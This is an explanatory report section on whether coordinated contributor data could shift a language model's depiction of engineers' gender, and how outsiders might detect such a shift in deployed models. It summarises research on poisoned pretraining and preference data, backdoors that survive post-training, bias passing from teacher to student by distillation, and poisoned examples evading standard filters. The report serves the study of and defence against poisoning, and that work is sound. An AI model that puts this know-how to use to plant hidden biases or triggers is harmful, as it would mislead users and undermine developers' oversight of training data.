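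Even perfect retraining experiments may not settle how to divide responsibility between contributors. Suppose the frequency model has the same 10 clean texts about engineers as before, and two contributors each add 100 texts about women. The share of women rises from 30% to 97%. Without either one of the contributors, it would still have been 94%, so removing one lowers the share by only 3 points, even though together they raised it by 67. The Shapley value is one way to divide the total. It averages each contributor's effect over every order in which they could have joined. The first to join raises the share by 64 points and the second by 3, so each would be responsible for about 33 points.

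## Would the shift survive in a deployed model, and could outsiders detect it?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested a model straight after training it on the poisoned or curated data. A commercial developer usually takes further steps before releasing a model, such as filtering the examples, mixing them with far more data and then training the model on something else. Outsiders who later suspect a shift usually can't retrain the model or read its training data, so they can only examine its answers.

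### Four routes into a deployed model

| Route | Whose answers could change | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Users of every model trained on that text | Filtering, deduplication, dilution and all of post-training |
| Instruction data from contractors or shared datasets | Users of every model fine-tuned on it, and of models trained on those models' answers | Review by the developer, and other examples about the same jobs |
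| User conversations and ratings | All users of the next version | The developer chooses which conversations and ratings to use |
| A customer's own fine-tuning | Only users of that customer's copy | Few, because this training comes last |

Anyone can post text on the web, but it would be mixed with an enormous volume of other text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to land just before its regular public snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for the first OLMo models, so such an attacker could control just under 0.3% of the total. Reaching that share would take a far larger campaign than a few hundred stories.

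Contractors have more influence per example. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues point out in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) that thousands of people may write instruction data remotely with little supervision, and that a contributor can defend a slanted answer as a creative choice.

User ratings can become preference data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies whether feedback from users can plant false claims in the answers a model gives everyone. The training method may matter. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that planting a backdoor required poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data with DPO, compared with at least 4% with methods based on PPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

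Outsiders can search the training data only if the developer publishes it, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the full training data of their leading models. Their public documents are more useful for learning when a model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reviewed 43 passages from the documents of five developers and one hosting company, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The review, which did not cover training data, found that companies promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and that no contract guarantees a stable model.

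Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider serves the same model differently, from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. OpenAI acknowledges in its documents that infrastructure changes, made a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

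### Can pretraining poison survive post-training?

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, as a developer would. Three of the four effects they tried to plant were still measurable afterwards. When given a trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish or repeated the user's prompt. The gibberish effect persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

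The third effect is closest to a demographic shift because it needed no trigger. The poisoned documents were short dialogues that always favoured one side of a comparison, such as HP printers over Epson ones, or gave a false answer, such as that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did on reworded questions. The researchers compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so this result, like a test of "he" against "she", doesn't show whether the model would write the planted answer in an open-ended response.

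The fourth effect, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably persist. This fits the earlier argument about competing examples, because safety training directly contradicts that behaviour, whereas few post-training conversations were presumably about Epson printers. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour well. Stories about engineers are probably an intermediate case. Post-training data contains some, and they may reinforce or counteract the shift, since post-training raised the share of women in Olmo 3's stories.

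A small coordinated dataset would also fall far short of a 0.1% rate. In Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 0.1% is 5.9 billion tokens, or nearly 10 million stories of 600 tokens each. Five hundred such stories would make up about 0.000005%. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for the backdoor, but almost no ordinary text competed with them.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, might have weakened the planted opinions. Zhang and colleagues describe 100 comparisons with 40 training questions each, or 4,000 dialogues. At about 50 tokens per dialogue, filling a budget of 100 million tokens would take roughly 500 copies of each. A developer who deduplicated the data after the poisoning could remove most of those copies. Five hundred differently written stories would be much harder to catch this way. Zhang and colleagues argue that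 fluent English without offensive content would also pass most quality filters, but they did not test any.

### A bias that passes from teacher to student

A shift can pass from the model that first learned it to another model. Developers often make a small model by *distillation*, which means training it (the student) on answers written by a larger model (the teacher). Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on 10,000 examples, 25 of which (0.25%) were poisoned. The poisoned examples were summaries of product reviews that included an advertisement for an invented company called Gibble. The researchers then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 5,000 other requests.

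They also planted habits involving a theme instead of a fixed word. In one case, the poisoned examples were children's poems set in the United States, although their titles didn't suggest a location.

| Planted habit | Clean teacher | Poisoned teacher | Student of the poisoned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising Gibble in review summaries | 0% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Setting children's poems in the United States | 0.2% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
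| Suggesting meat dishes in recipe summaries | 0% | 46.8% | 72.4% |

The poem experiment is among the best evidence that a small coordinated dataset could work. The request is ordinary, the model writes freely, and the planted detail is a category (any American place) that the prompt leaves open. The experiment used full fine-tuning, which was much less effective than LoRA in PoisonForge. The habit did not depend on shared weights, since the teacher was Gemma 2 9B and the student was Qwen2 7B.

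The setting of a poem is still easier to change than the description of an engineer. The clean teacher almost never set a poem in the United States, so there was probably no strong default to override, and most poems need no location. The poisoned requests came from one of the student's tasks, and the teacher's ordinary training tasks were different from the student's, so the teacher's fine-tuning data probably contained no clean poems to compete with the poisoned ones, as in PoisonForge.

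The student exceeded its teacher in every pairing that Chaudhari and colleagues report, although its higher rate for the advertisements could be chance, because the results varied by 7 to 10 points across three runs. One likely reason for the pattern is that the student trained on many more biased examples. It trained on 500 of the teacher's answers for the target task, and if 69.4% contained the advertisement, that is about 350 examples, compared with the teacher's 25. A student that only copied its teacher's frequencies would still have stopped at 69.4%, so something else must have raised the rate.

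Distillation also made the advertisement spread further when the researchers poisoned 50 examples from various tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, it appeared in 5.6% of the teacher's answers and 33.4% of the student's. When they poisoned a single task, the advertisement stayed within that task in both models.

Standard filters missed the poisoned examples. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, its toxicity scores were zero, and a language model that rated examples for bias gave it ordinary scores. However, none of these filters looked for the specific habit the examples taught. They would also miss a story about a female engineer, which is unobjectionable on its own. To detect a skew, a developer would have to count the male and female engineers across the whole dataset.

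Even a persistent shift may not last long, because developers retire their models. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027. Whether the shift reaches the next model depends on whether the developer reuses the data or trains on the old model's answers.

### Repeating the same prompts

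Suppose a newspaper collects 1,500 stories about engineers from a chat model in January and another 1,500 in June, and the share of women rises from 60% to 65%. Sampling error is the main uncertainty in judging whether the deployed model changed, and by the earlier calculation 1,500 stories per date would usually be enough to detect a rise of this size. The newspaper is comparing two specific models, so variation between training seeds matters only if it also asks why the share rose.

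Facchini ran this type of audit on investment decisions. The models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether and how much to invest. The profiles varied the founder's name, gender and university. GPT-4.1 answered the same 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, under a version name that is supposed to refer to a fixed model. Taken together, the nine effects of gender, origin and university differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). The advantage of attending an elite university, for example, fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. However, no single effect changed significantly under the strictest test, which allows for the small number of names.

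The gender effect barely changed. Female founders received 0.18 standard deviations more than male founders in 2025 and 0.22 more in 2026, but the difference was 0.18 again five weeks later. Without the third measurement, the rise might have looked like a trend. The effect in Claude Fable 5.1 changed more over the same five weeks, with a statistically significant rise from 0.41 to 0.50 in favour of women. One possible cause is a change in how Anthropic served the model, since the service ran at two very different speeds during the second test.

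Auditors therefore need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing is supposed to have changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, while the GPT model tested did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. The paper recommends repeating some of the old prompts when combining data from different dates.

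The prompts have to be identical and in the same order. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots' scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on one day. But the question order also changed between days and not within a day, so it may have caused some of the apparent drift.

### Testing whether two sets of answers match

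An outsider can also test for any change in a model's answers, without choosing a trait in advance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. For each pair of answers to one prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the collections is

$$\text{distance} = \bar{k}_{\text{old, old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old, new}}$$

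where each $\bar{k}$ is an average number of matching positions. If two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new ones also match at 12, and an old and a new one match at 10, the distance is 4. If the model has not changed, the distance should be close to zero. A permutation test can show whether 4 is surprisingly large.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically caught compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released.

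This sensitivity is also a drawback for a demographic audit, because a positive result might be unrelated to gender. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that differences in serving software can make two copies of the same model look different. The test also had almost no power when only a fifth of the answers came from a substitute model, so it could miss a change rolled out to a fraction of users.

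*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test for changes in one chosen behaviour. An auditor can check the result after every prompt without raising the false alarm rate. The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and gives the old and new models the same prompts. In a version for gender, the stake might grow by 10% each time only the new model writes a woman, shrink by 10% each time only the old one does, and otherwise stay the same. If the models are equally likely to write women, the bets gain nothing on average and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a shift. With the best bet size, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% women would take about 1,100 pairs of stories on average. The paper tested the method on toxicity and translation, not on gender.

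Cheaper monitoring can help date a change. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none in the 19 OpenAI services. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect. The method requires token probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them.

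*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model can flip the answer to such a prompt. If "he" and "she" were equally likely after some fragment, a change that raised "she" from 50% to 52.5% at temperature 1 would raise it to more than 99.9% at temperature 0.01. Such a prompt would be excellent for detecting that the model had changed, but it would be a very poor measure of how much the stories had changed.

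### Comparing with other prompts and other models

Comparing a model with a rival over the same dates can rule out some explanations for a shift. If the share of women among the engineers one model describes rises from 60% to 72%, while the rival's rises from 58% to 61%, the first model's share has risen by 9 points more. Using the same prompts and labeller for both models makes it less likely that a change in the method caused the rise.

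The same subtraction works with other prompts to the suspected model. A rise confined to engineers fits a dataset about engineers better than a rise in every job does, since a new system prompt or a later stage of post-training could easily affect all jobs at once. But either subtraction could hide part of the effect, because a coordinated dataset may affect jobs it never mentions, and the rival may have trained on it too if it is on the public web.

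### Changes between versions

Successive commercial models can differ greatly even when no one suspects a coordinated dataset. Facchini compared four models with their successors, measuring in standard deviations how much more each model invested in female founders than in male ones.

| Developer | Older model | Advantage for women | Successor | Advantage for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.15 |
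| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.19 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.54 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | 0.07 | Mistral Large 2512 | 0.19 |

Only DeepSeek's change in the gender effect remained significant after correction for all the comparisons between old and new models. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day, but tested the models in each of the other pairs a year apart. The models were making decisions about people whose gender was given in the prompt, so the results don't show whether the gender of the engineers they invent changed too.

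Over a longer period, a gender difference can even reverse. For *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected 450,000 continuations of phrases such as "Women can" from 15 OpenAI models. Continuations about men were slightly more positive than those about women in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but clearly less positive in GPT-4 and GPT-5. The change from models that continue text to chat assistants that answer it may explain part of the reversal.

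The apparent trend also depends on how bias is measured. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports that explicit demographic bias fell from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, while implicit bias, measured through simulated decisions, persisted or increased. Because such changes happen between versions anyway, an outsider who finds that a new model describes more female engineers than its predecessor can't tell from that alone whether a coordinated dataset was the cause.

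### Why answers alone can't identify the cause

Several causes unrelated to training can change what users see. In 2025, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, altered system prompts changed the version of Grok on the social network X three times, and infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how poisoned documents can bias a model's answers about gender without any training if the model retrieves them before answering. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-4.1 or had silently substituted another model, and the 2025 test did not record which model had answered.

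Outsiders can learn more from open-weight models because they can run the old and new weights on their own computers with the same software and settings. If the share of women among the people described still differs, the cause is in the weights, not in system prompts, filters or routing. This comparison doesn't identify the training examples responsible, because a new version usually differs from the old one in much more than one small dataset.

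Attributing the shift to a coordinated dataset would still require a controlled retraining comparison. Both that comparison and influence scores require the training data. Without it, outsiders can at most establish that the distribution changed, roughly when, and whether outputs for other prompts or from other models changed at the same time.

People who contribute examples can learn slightly more by planting a harmless marker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers do this to study how planted behaviour survives training. A contributor could give several engineers in their stories the same invented surname and later check whether the model uses it. If it does, and no other source contains the name, the model has probably learned from those stories. That still wouldn't prove that the stories had raised the share of women among the people it describes.
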